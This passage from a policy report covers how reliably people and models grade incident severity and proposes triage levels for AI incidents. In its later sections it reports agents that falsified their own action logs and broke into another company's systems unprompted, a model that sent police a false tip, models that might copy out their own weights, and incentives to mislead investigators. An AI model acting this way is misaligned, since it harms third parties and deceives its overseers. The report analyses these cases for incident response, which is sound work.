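Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". If each official had called half the incidents urgent, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Because grave incidents are rare, two graders may reach a high raw percentage of agreement simply by both recognising the trivial ones.

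### Scoring the same software flaws twice

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough test of a cyber scale. It covers CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws. The 196 participants all used CVSS at work, and each scored four of eight real security problems under version 3.1 from short written descriptions.

Users disagreed most about "scope", meaning whether an attack can do damage beyond the faulty component. For each of five flaws, about 60% of users answered no and 40% yes, with agreement close to chance. One user wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4 no longer includes the question. Users also disagreed about a flaw that lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page. In the official examples, a victim's visit to the page counts as user interaction, but only 58% of users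 counted it.

Nine months later, 59 of the users rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% of these users changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward, so the users had not simply become stricter.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often users gave the officially correct answers. Users who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all users had never read it. One user admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a "low" score. Some users of aviation matrices similarly adjust the inputs until a hazard is rated green. Even so, about 80% of the CVSS users considered it useful.

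### Grading harm to patients

Hospital staff grade harm to people, which is closer to what an AI triage desk would do. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine incidents on a seven-level scale. The levels ran from a hazard that had not yet caused an error to a "sentinel event", an error that may have contributed to a death. The nurses' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many graders, was only 0.21.

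The nurses' grades could differ widely. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% called the harm moderate, 23% severe and 36% a sentinel event. Some were probably grading what had happened (realised severity) and others what a wrong diagnosis might lead to (potential severity).

American hospital managers agreed more closely when using a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety events* (Williams et al., 2015) found a kappa of 0.51. After the agency revised the scale, agreement rose on some scenarios and fell on others, and the overall kappa was 0.47. Managers had trouble separating "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" in the old version, and "moderate" harm from the adjacent categories in the new one. More experienced graders reached a kappa of 0.58 with the new version, which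 is still moderate agreement.

### How well do models grade AI incidents?

There is less evidence on AI incidents. In Mylius's 2025 spot checks, a model's grade differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. These gaps were more common in qualitative categories, such as civil rights, than in numerical ones, such as financial loss. Some much larger gaps came from sparse or inconsistent news reports.

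The tracker scored harm from 0 to 10 until June 2025, when it switched to five levels and tightened the definitions, according to an AI Incident Tracker update (2025). A two-point gap on the old scale is therefore roughly one level on the new one, and the 20% figure does not apply to the new scale.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker now says that its model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study that made this comparison. Two reviewers independently graded ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, then discussed their differences and settled on consensus grades. The researchers compared eight models' grades with that consensus.

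On severity, the two reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31, even though this measure gives partial credit for grades that are close. Several models matched or beat that figure, so the tracker's statement is fair, but the standard is low. The comparison also favours the models because they were compared with the consensus the reviewers reached through discussion, which removes some of each reviewer's slips. A model can therefore agree with the consensus more than the reviewers agreed with each other without being a better grader than either. The pilot's 100 pairs of severity grades also came from only ten incidents.

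The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Across all the classifications, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%, although Haiku was among the models that most clearly beat the human figure on severity. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistent grades aren't necessarily correct.

People also find it hard to agree on harm that may not have happened yet. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. When reports could not confirm whether harm had fully occurred, annotators could flag a plausible worst case. On a random sample of 150 incidents, two annotators' kappa for these flags was 0.58. Their agreement on the category of harm was 0.73 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which by the usual standard supports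 only tentative conclusions. Neither figure measures agreement on severity levels.

### Disagreements about facts, anchors and values

Graders could disagree about one of those incidents for different reasons. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Graders might disagree about the facts, such as whether the student was hurt. They might agree on the facts but disagree about what the anchors cover. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a loss of rights and freedoms because there was no bodily injury, but another grader might have given more weight to the student's fear and coded it as psychological harm. Or they might agree on both and still disagree about values, such as whether handcuffing an innocent child is worse than a $50,000 theft.

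If a news story leaves out a fact that graders need, neither better anchors nor another grader reading the same story can supply it. Someone has to call the school to find out. Until then, an "unknown" option on the form at least stops graders from making different guesses.

Disagreements about anchors are the easiest to reduce. When MIT's researchers added five clarifications to the instructions for a different task, sorting incidents by EU AI Act risk level, Opus 4.6 rose to the human level of agreement. They developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. New wording can also move the confusion from one pair of levels to another, as happened with the American harm scale, so designers need to test a revision before they adopt it.

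Training helps graders agree only if it covers the scale. Nearly all the Korean nurses had received patient safety training, but only 63% said it had included the grading criteria. Practice on cases with agreed grades would address the disagreement more directly than further general safety training.

The effect of graders' values is harder to isolate. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability rated how harmful 175 chatbot prompts were, from 1 to 5. The raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how high a number to give, and shared examples for each number could reduce it. But each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience. That may reflect different values, or knowledge that the others lacked.

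The same study shows how much the result can depend on the person who settles disputes. Two raters judged each of 525 chatbot responses harmful or safe. They agreed that 67 were harmful and disagreed on 143. A fifth person judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful, which brought the total to 124, or 24%. Depending on that person's judgments, the share could have been anywhere from 13% to 40%.

*A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* recommends reviewers from the same institution with similar training and experience. This would probably raise agreement, but graders with the same background may also overlook the same harms. For AI incidents that affect disabled people or children, it seems better to keep graders with varied backgrounds and have the scheme's designers settle the value questions openly.

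### What a second grader adds

Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Measuring Harm in Health Care* that a single clinician would put about 5% of severe-harm reviews in the wrong category, and that adding a second clinician would greatly improve reliability. How much a second grader helps a triage desk depends on what happens when the two disagree.

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), thirty trained doctors judged whether medical care had caused each of 319 poor outcomes. They were judging causation rather than severity, but AI reporting duties depend on causation too. The median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26. Since nobody knew the right answers, the researchers estimated them statistically from the pattern of ratings. By these estimates, an average doctor recognised 64% of the outcomes that care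 had caused and wrongly blamed care for 17% of the others.

If doctors make their mistakes independently, those two figures give the following results for different rules:

| Rule for deciding that care caused the outcome | Real cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor says so | 64% | 17% |
| Both of two doctors say so | 41% | 3% |
| Either of two doctors says so | 87% | 31% |
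| At least two of three say so | 70% | 8% |
| All three say so | 26% | 0.5% |

Forster and colleagues conclude that at least three doctors must all agree before anyone can be 95% certain that care was to blame. That rule suits a researcher counting medical errors, but a triage desk using it would miss about three-quarters of the real cases. Escalating an incident when either of two graders rates it serious would miss far fewer but raise more false alarms. Running the same model twice would help much less than you would expect from the table, because both runs would make many of the same mistakes.

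### Errors near a reporting threshold

Most grading errors have no effect on who must report. Suppose a law requires reports at level 4 and above, and that of 1,000 incidents, 700 are truly at level 1, 190 at level 2, 80 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 10 at level 5. For each incident, a grader has a 10% chance of going one level too high and a 10% chance of going one too low, wherever such a level exists. On average the grader makes 129 errors, but only ten change whether a report is required. The grader puts eight level 3 incidents at level 4 and two level 4 incidents at level 3.

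Only those ten errors would change which incidents companies report. Companies would report 36 incidents instead of 30, including eight (22% of the 36) that should not have been reported, and would leave out two serious ones. The desk would catch all ten errors by rechecking every incident graded 3 or 4, which is only about 11% of the incidents.

The effect was large among the doctors in Forster's study. They used a six-point scale, on which 3 meant that care was slightly less likely than not to be the cause and 4 meant slightly more likely. A score of 4 or above counted as an adverse event. The share of cases scored as adverse events ranged from 7% for the strictest doctor to 68% for the most generous, and no case was scored as one by every doctor. The EU's test of a "reasonable likelihood" that AI caused an incident requires a similar judgement, so a company's choice of reviewer could determine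 whether it reports an incident.

Agreement also depends on which categories graders have to tell apart. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* reports kappas of 0.53 to 0.55 when clinicians separated preventable drug reactions from unpreventable ones. The kappas fell to between 0.30 and 0.40 when they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable, so a distinction like that would be a poor choice for a legal threshold.

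CVSS has the same problem at 9.0, where "critical" begins. An Adobe Acrobat flaw in Wunder's study scores 7.8 with the official answers. A grader who decides that the attack comes over the network, as about 40% did, gets 8.8. Also answering yes to the scope question raises the score to 9.6. A company that patches critical flaws first would treat this flaw differently depending on two answers that professionals dispute.

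### When new facts change the grade

A grade can also change because the facts have changed. An official could have correctly given the Synnovis attack one grade in June 2024 and a different one a year later, after the hospital had linked it to a death.

The chance of such a change depends on how uncertain the first estimate is and how close it lies to a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues describe uncertain totals with a multiplying factor, and the same method can be applied to a single incident. Suppose early estimates of a death toll are within a factor of five of the truth 95% of the time, and level 4 starts at 100 deaths:

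| First estimate of deaths | First grade | Chance that the true toll is on the other side of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below level 4 | Under 0.1% |
| 40 | Below level 4 | 13% |
| 90 | Below level 4 | 45% |
| 500 | Level 4 or above | 2.5% |

The toll can't be lower than the number of confirmed deaths. If the first estimate was 90 and officials have since confirmed 60 deaths, the chance that the toll exceeds 100 rises from 45% to 65%. The incident then more likely than not belongs at level 4, even though nobody has revised the estimate. Grades can also fall, for instance when investigators find that AI played no part in a death.

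A triage desk needs to keep every earlier grade, with its date and the evidence available at the time, so that it can tell a grader's mistake from a change in the facts.

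## What thresholds should AI incident triage use?

A triage desk has to grade incidents before the facts are settled, and its graders will sometimes disagree, so it needs rules that people can apply quickly and correct later. The rules below are this report's own synthesis of the schemes described so far. No government has adopted them, and officials would need to test them on past incidents before relying on them. Some of the numbers follow a precedent, while others are conventions that could be half or twice as large and about as easy to defend.

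### Four levels, each with an action

The rules are for a national regulator's triage desk and the companies that report to it. An incident gets the highest level that any rule gives it.

| Level | Action | Deadline | Basis for the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Log | The company records the incident in a form that staff can search | 7 days | Convention |
| 2 Internal review | Company staff who did not build the system find out what failed | Start within 5 working days | Convention |
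| 3 Regulator | The company notifies the regulator | 72 hours, or a phone call within 1 hour if anyone is still in danger | New York's RAISE Act; CISA's rule for federal agencies |
| 4 Cross-border alert | The company notifies the regulator, which alerts other countries | 24 hours for the company, then 24 for the regulator | California's rule for imminent danger; INES |

An incident's level determines who is told about it and how fast, but not where the desk sends its response team. The team goes first to any incident, whatever its level, in which delay has at least a one-in-ten chance of causing a death or a life-changing injury. If several incidents meet that threshold, or none does, the desk compares the harm it could still prevent in each, valuing a death at $15 million, close to the US Department of Transportation's figure.

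The one-in-ten threshold is a convention. With a threshold of one in 1,000, almost any hospital outage would go to the front of the queue, while with one in two, the Synnovis attack might not have gone there on the first morning.

The two deadlines at level 3 serve different people. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that governments should work out which decisions a report will inform before setting its deadline and contents to match. Responders need a call within the hour but can act on a few facts. Officials deciding whether other companies have the same fault need more detail, which a company can rarely supply on the first day.

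### Deaths and life-changing injuries

A death or life-changing injury puts an incident at level 3 if specific evidence suggests that an AI system contributed. "Life-changing" has the same meaning as in European aviation law, so it includes paralysis. The FDA's test for medical devices is similar and requires only that a device was a possible factor in a death. One death is also enough to meet the threshold in the EU's rules for cloud companies.

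Many people who die will have used AI shortly beforehand. If 10 million people in a country use a chatbot every week and 0.5% of them die each year, about 960 of them will die each week, nearly all from causes unrelated to the chatbot. The desk should therefore ask for evidence of how the system might have contributed, such as a transcript, a system log, a doctor's note or a relative's account. Two graders should review the evidence separately, and a "yes" from either should be enough.

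Requiring proof would have excluded the Synnovis death for a year. Lowering the threshold to include minor injuries would add far more cases. A 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, cited by Wei and Heim, found that under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 18% caused minor or temporary harm. If AI incidents followed that pattern, fewer than 10 in every 1,000 would meet a threshold of major harm, and including minor or temporary harm would raise the number to about 190.

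### Events that escalate before anyone is hurt

Three kinds of event go straight to level 4:

- a model gives someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a frontier model's weights leave the developer's control, whether a thief or the model itself copies them
- an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems without its operator's instruction

The precedent is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, under which countries must report smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza regardless of how many people have caught it or whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because of this precedent and partly because officials can rarely determine intent during triage.

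By contrast, NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat a hijacked agent's actions as primarily a control incident. That distinction helps engineers find the cause. It should not affect an urgent warning, because the company whose systems the agent has entered is in the same danger whether or not the agent was hijacked.

The list avoids the phrase "loss of control", which is hard to apply quickly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This definition works for planning, but an official would have to decide what is potentially catastrophic. It is easier to recognise a break-in from computer logs.

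False alarms are the strongest argument against such a list. Suppose a developer's software flags one in a million of its 500 million weekly conversations as possible help with a weapon. Sending every flag to the regulator would produce 500 alerts a week. If a specialist first had to confirm that the model had given expert-level help, the regulator might receive five alerts, or none. The specialist would have to finish that check within the 24 hours, so the developer needs specialists on call.

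A short list will also miss new dangers, so officials should review it every year. A catch-all such as "any significant uninstructed action" would cover more of these dangers, but it would also trigger cross-border alerts for minor incidents such as Anthropic's 20 incomplete visa forms.

### Near misses and the safeguards that held

For a near miss, the grader starts with the level that the worst credible harm would have received. A harm is credible if the grader can name each step towards it and each step has either happened before or been shown in a test. The grader then subtracts one level for each independent safeguard that staff have confirmed was still working, up to a maximum of two levels. The final grade cannot be lower than the level for any harm that has already happened, which avoids a weakness in the European aviation scheme.

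For example, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The worst credible harm is that armed officers kill or badly injure an innocent person, which would be level 3. The grade stays at level 3 unless the police confirm that detectives check such tips before acting. That would mean one safeguard remained, and the grade would fall to level 2.

The method comes from aviation. Japan's AI Safety Institute uses two related criteria in its incident response framework: whether people can see what an AI system is doing, and whether they can contain it. But nobody has good data on how often AI safeguards fail, so counting one level per safeguard is a convention.

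Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose two safeguards each miss one failure in ten. If they are independent, both will miss only one in 100. But if a single flaw defeats both in one case out of 20, they jointly miss at least one in 20, five times what a grader who assumed independence would expect. An agent's own record of its actions shouldn't count as confirmation. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified theirs, and Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

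If triage also counted assumed safeguards, many incidents would move down a level, mostly based on claims by the company that built the safeguards. Counting no safeguards would rate every near miss by its worst possible outcome and fill level 3 with events that were never close to hurting anyone.

### Lines for breadth and money

These are the candidate lines for harm that has happened or that the desk expects:

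| Kind of harm | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4, if the same cause could do harm in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | An injury that needs medical treatment | 1 death or life-changing injury | 10 deaths or life-changing injuries |
| Breadth | 1,000 people | 100,000 people | 1 million people |
| Money | $100,000 | $15 million | No line |

Breadth covers people who can't get an essential service they need and people whose privacy or other rights the incident violates. The threshold of 100,000 people and the level 2 threshold for money come from the EU's rules for banks, with only the currency changed. The other breadth thresholds and the figure of 10 deaths are conventions.

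The $15 million threshold for losses follows from the threshold for deaths. One death and a $15 million loss reach the same level, so the scale implicitly values a life at close to the official American figure. A $1 million threshold would value a life at about a fourteenth of that figure. With a $1 billion threshold, the regulator would hear about an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover but might not about the one on M&S and Co-op.

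Money alone can't take an incident above level 3, so no financial loss can outrank a death. A low financial loss can't reduce a grade, because the rules take the highest level, not an average. On financial loss alone, a $50 billion incident would share a level with a single death, which a critic could fairly question. But a loss that large would usually interrupt payments, power or another essential service for more than a million people, which would raise the incident to level 4 for breadth.

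Each child counts as ten people towards breadth, and so does each person whose leaked records reveal something like an HIV result. The factor of ten is a convention, but without it a leak of 900 patients' HIV results would stay at level 1. Weighting people instead of raising levels also gives the same result whether graders adjust before or after grouping incidents.

These thresholds will still miss some serious cases. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls far below California's catastrophic thresholds. Under the thresholds proposed here, it would reach only level 2 unless someone suffered a life-changing injury. Lowering the level 3 threshold to 10,000 people would send the breach to the regulator, but it would also send many brief outages.

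Graders also have to agree on what to count. Researchers who found an exposed database at Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on an account. If each address belonged to one person, 35,000 people were affected and the incident is level 2. Counting tokens instead would make it level 4, which is closer to how severe Gomez and colleagues thought the potential harm was.

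### Small harms that add up

The regulator adds together incidents that have the same cause and occur within any six-month period, as EU banks must, and counts each person once. A practical test for "the same cause" is whether one fix would have prevented all the incidents. Suppose a faulty model cuts off benefit payments to 40,000 people in January, a different 40,000 in March and another 40,000 in May. Each incident is level 2, but together they affect 120,000 people and reach level 3. A 30-day window would not combine these incidents, while a five-year window would also group new faults with ones corrected long ago.

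Harm with no clear start needs a threshold based on its rate instead. In the earlier chatbot example, the company notifies the regulator if harmful outputs in its weekly sample rise more than three standard deviations above a fixed baseline. A lower threshold would cause many more false alarms. Suppose the regulator tracks five kinds of harm at each of 20 companies, which gives 100 weekly counts. If the counts vary normally, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce about seven false alarms a year, and a threshold of two would produce about 118.

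Each series also needs a fixed ceiling to catch harm that is high but steady. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to a service becomes intolerable. The candidate ceiling is the breadth line of 100,000 people harmed within six months.

Totals can fall while some users become less safe. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm, and they recommend targeted protection for those still exposed. They decline to give an estimate when plausible figures span more than a hundredfold range. A triage team facing a range that wide should require better measurements before it assigns a grade.

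Such limits are hard to use across the industry because companies measure different things and because baselines are hard to set. Gomez and colleagues note that too few AI incidents have been recorded to provide reliable baselines, and that the developers who hold enough data would be setting baselines for themselves.

### Publicity as a reason to look

News coverage never changes an incident's grade. But if a national news outlet covers an incident, or the desk receives 50 complaints about one system in a week, an official spends half a day looking for unreported harm, and the desk publishes what it knows within two working days. INES is the precedent for this approach.

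Both numbers are conventions. If local coverage were enough to trigger a check and led to 20 checks a week, the work would occupy two officials full time. If the desk waited until a minister asked, it would mostly investigate cases that were already well known. Even with a sensible threshold, harms that no reporter notices would go unchecked, so for every check that publicity prompts, the official should also check one level 1 incident chosen at random.

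### What low thresholds cost

Regulators who set their thresholds too low can receive more reports than they can read. Near misses add the most reports. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If a ratio of 300 to 1 held for AI, a country with 100 harmful incidents a year would have 30,000 near misses. At two hours each, reading them all would take about 35 full-time officials. If the reporting threshold were level 3 and only one near miss in 50 reached it, regulators would receive 600 near-miss reports a year, which one official could read.

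A large number of reports can be manageable. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. NASA runs the system, removes names from them, and regularly sends out warnings about hazards. Since NASA doesn't regulate airlines, people can report their own mistakes to it with less fear of punishment.

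American railways copied the system, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A voluntary AI system could fail the same way, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing developers would share the technical details that make such reports useful.

In US cybersecurity, much of the reporting burden comes from duplication. The government uses 13 separate forms and 10 websites for incident reports, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting rules accept another agency's form, according to a federal count that Healey quotes. CISA revised its own form in November 2026 to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). But the new form also asks for more detail about attackers' techniques,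 and a mandatory reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still waiting for White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

A single point of contact would spare companies some of this work. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each one to the right agency. It makes sense to merge duplicate reports rather than reject them, because they can add information. In the US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources.

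Raising a threshold has drawbacks too, as does leaving a gap in it. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach reporting laws, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 analysis by Kesari that Wei and Heim summarise. Vague rules also make evasion easier. When US car safety officials asked for documents about defects without clearly defining them, manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that the faults concerned safety, though one later recalled its cars for the same faults.

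### Rival designs

GovAI would spend more effort on what happens after a report. Besides reports of near misses, it wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, better ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever ran it, and a plan to fix each failure, with officials checking that companies carry it out. The EU doesn't require an outside investigation even when a company reports an incident.

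An agency to investigate incidents would be the most useful addition to the rules above, which could help decide which events it should take on. Investigating everything at level 3 would probably need a large staff, so a new agency might begin with level 4. America's National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate.

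In a memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang object to reporting laws that apply only above a computing threshold. They would base the duty to report on how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it controls. They would also extend that duty to companies that deploy models as well as those that train them. By early 2026, they write, people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloads were for agents designed to work in unconstrained environments.

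The rules above follow their advice to ignore computing power, except that the trigger for stolen weights covers only frontier models. The drawback is that a small firm running a free model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Such a firm may have nobody to do an internal review, so the regulator would need to offer a short form and a helpline. Matias and Zhang also want to make reporting cheaper.

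The NIST-led practices apply to a narrower group, mainly organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI.) The practices recommend that each company establish its own severity scores but leave the design of those scores to future work, so two companies could grade the same break-in differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the agency's next tasks, which include sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities.

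Narrow catastrophic-harm triggers, such as California's, still take the least work to run. They generate few reports, which suits a government without the staff to read more. But a triage team that relied on them would learn about most failures from the news, usually too late to help.

### Provisional grades and who may lower them

The desk publishes every first grade as a provisional minimum, such as "at least level 3", and reviews it after 72 hours and again after 30 days. These intervals are conventions. If an incident disrupted health care, the desk reviews the grade again after a year, because the hospital took that long to report the Synnovis death. Wei and Heim suggest that companies report serious AI incidents soon after discovery and add details as they investigate.

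Anyone on duty can raise a grade alone. Lowering one takes two people, who must record the new evidence. At least one of them must work for neither the company nor the team that set the grade. A company can ask for a downgrade from level 3 or 4 but can't make one. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most of the early signs of AI incidents and have the least incentive to report them, so a company shouldn't make the final decision on its own case.

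If raising a grade is easy and lowering it is hard, too many incidents will end up with high grades. Suppose graders wrongly put 100 incidents at level 3 in a year, and each of the two reviews corrects half of the remaining mistakes. After the 30-day review, 25 would still be wrongly graded. To limit this, a level 3 or 4 grade could expire at that review unless an official renews it and gives a reason. Grades for deaths and life-changing injuries would not expire.

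A high grade should not automatically trigger a shutdown. Japan AISI warns that operators who can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. If the system helps run a hospital, switching it off could do more harm than the fault.

Deadlines also need a clear starting point. The incident report should give the dates when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when it told those affected. The false police tip shows why, since it took roughly two months to detect and report, according to Hoefer. The regulator could count the deadline from when a company's logs first contain evidence of the incident, even if nobody has read them. That would encourage monitoring, but it would also favour companies that keep no logs, so the rule would work only alongside GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve.

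### The four cases under these rules

The two cyberattacks were not AI incidents, so the table supposes that AI agents had carried them out on a criminal's instructions.

| Case | First grade | Later grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis | 3 | 3 | Missing blood tests could credibly kill, and later contributed to a death |
| Grok images | 3 | 3 or 4 | Continued use would soon violate the rights of more than 100,000 people |
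| Jaguar Land Rover | 3 | 3 | The expected loss exceeded $15 million |
| Hugging Face breach | 4 | 4 | Agents broke into another company's systems without instruction |

The Synnovis grade depends on how the desk treats the other laboratories that took over some of the hospitals' tests. If officials had confirmed on the first day that those laboratories could handle every urgent sample, they would have subtracted a level, and the attack might have stayed at level 2 until the hospital reported the death. Nobody could have confirmed that on the first morning, but an optimistic official might have done so a week later.

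The dispute over Grok is about the number of victims. The estimate of three million sexualised images doesn't include how many people they showed. An average of three images per person would mean about a million victims and a grade of level 4, while an average of 30 would mean about 100,000 victims and level 3. X could probably have produced a better figure than any outsider, so the regulator should have asked for one immediately.

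The Hugging Face breach gets the highest grade, above a patient's death, although it is not known to have hurt anyone. There are reasonable objections to that ranking, but the grade means only that other countries hear about the breach within two days, which is useful if similar agents are running there. The response team would go to a different incident unless the agents were still active and close to something that could kill.

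Choosing between the first two attacks is harder than their equal grades suggest. Under the rules, the team goes to Synnovis, because someone could die if help there is delayed. But if Jaguar Land Rover's $2.5 billion loss had been spread evenly over five weeks, restarting production a day sooner would have saved about $70 million, equivalent to preventing about five deaths at the value the US Department of Transportation uses. If the team could only remove a one-in-ten chance of a single death at the hospitals, choosing the hospitals would mean valuing a life at $700 million.

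A finance ministry might well reject that and use the $15 million rate throughout. A health ministry could reply that a carmaker can hire its own engineers, while patients waiting for blood results have no similar option. The rules follow the health ministry's reasoning. Before adopting them, a government should debate this choice more openly than any other in the rules.
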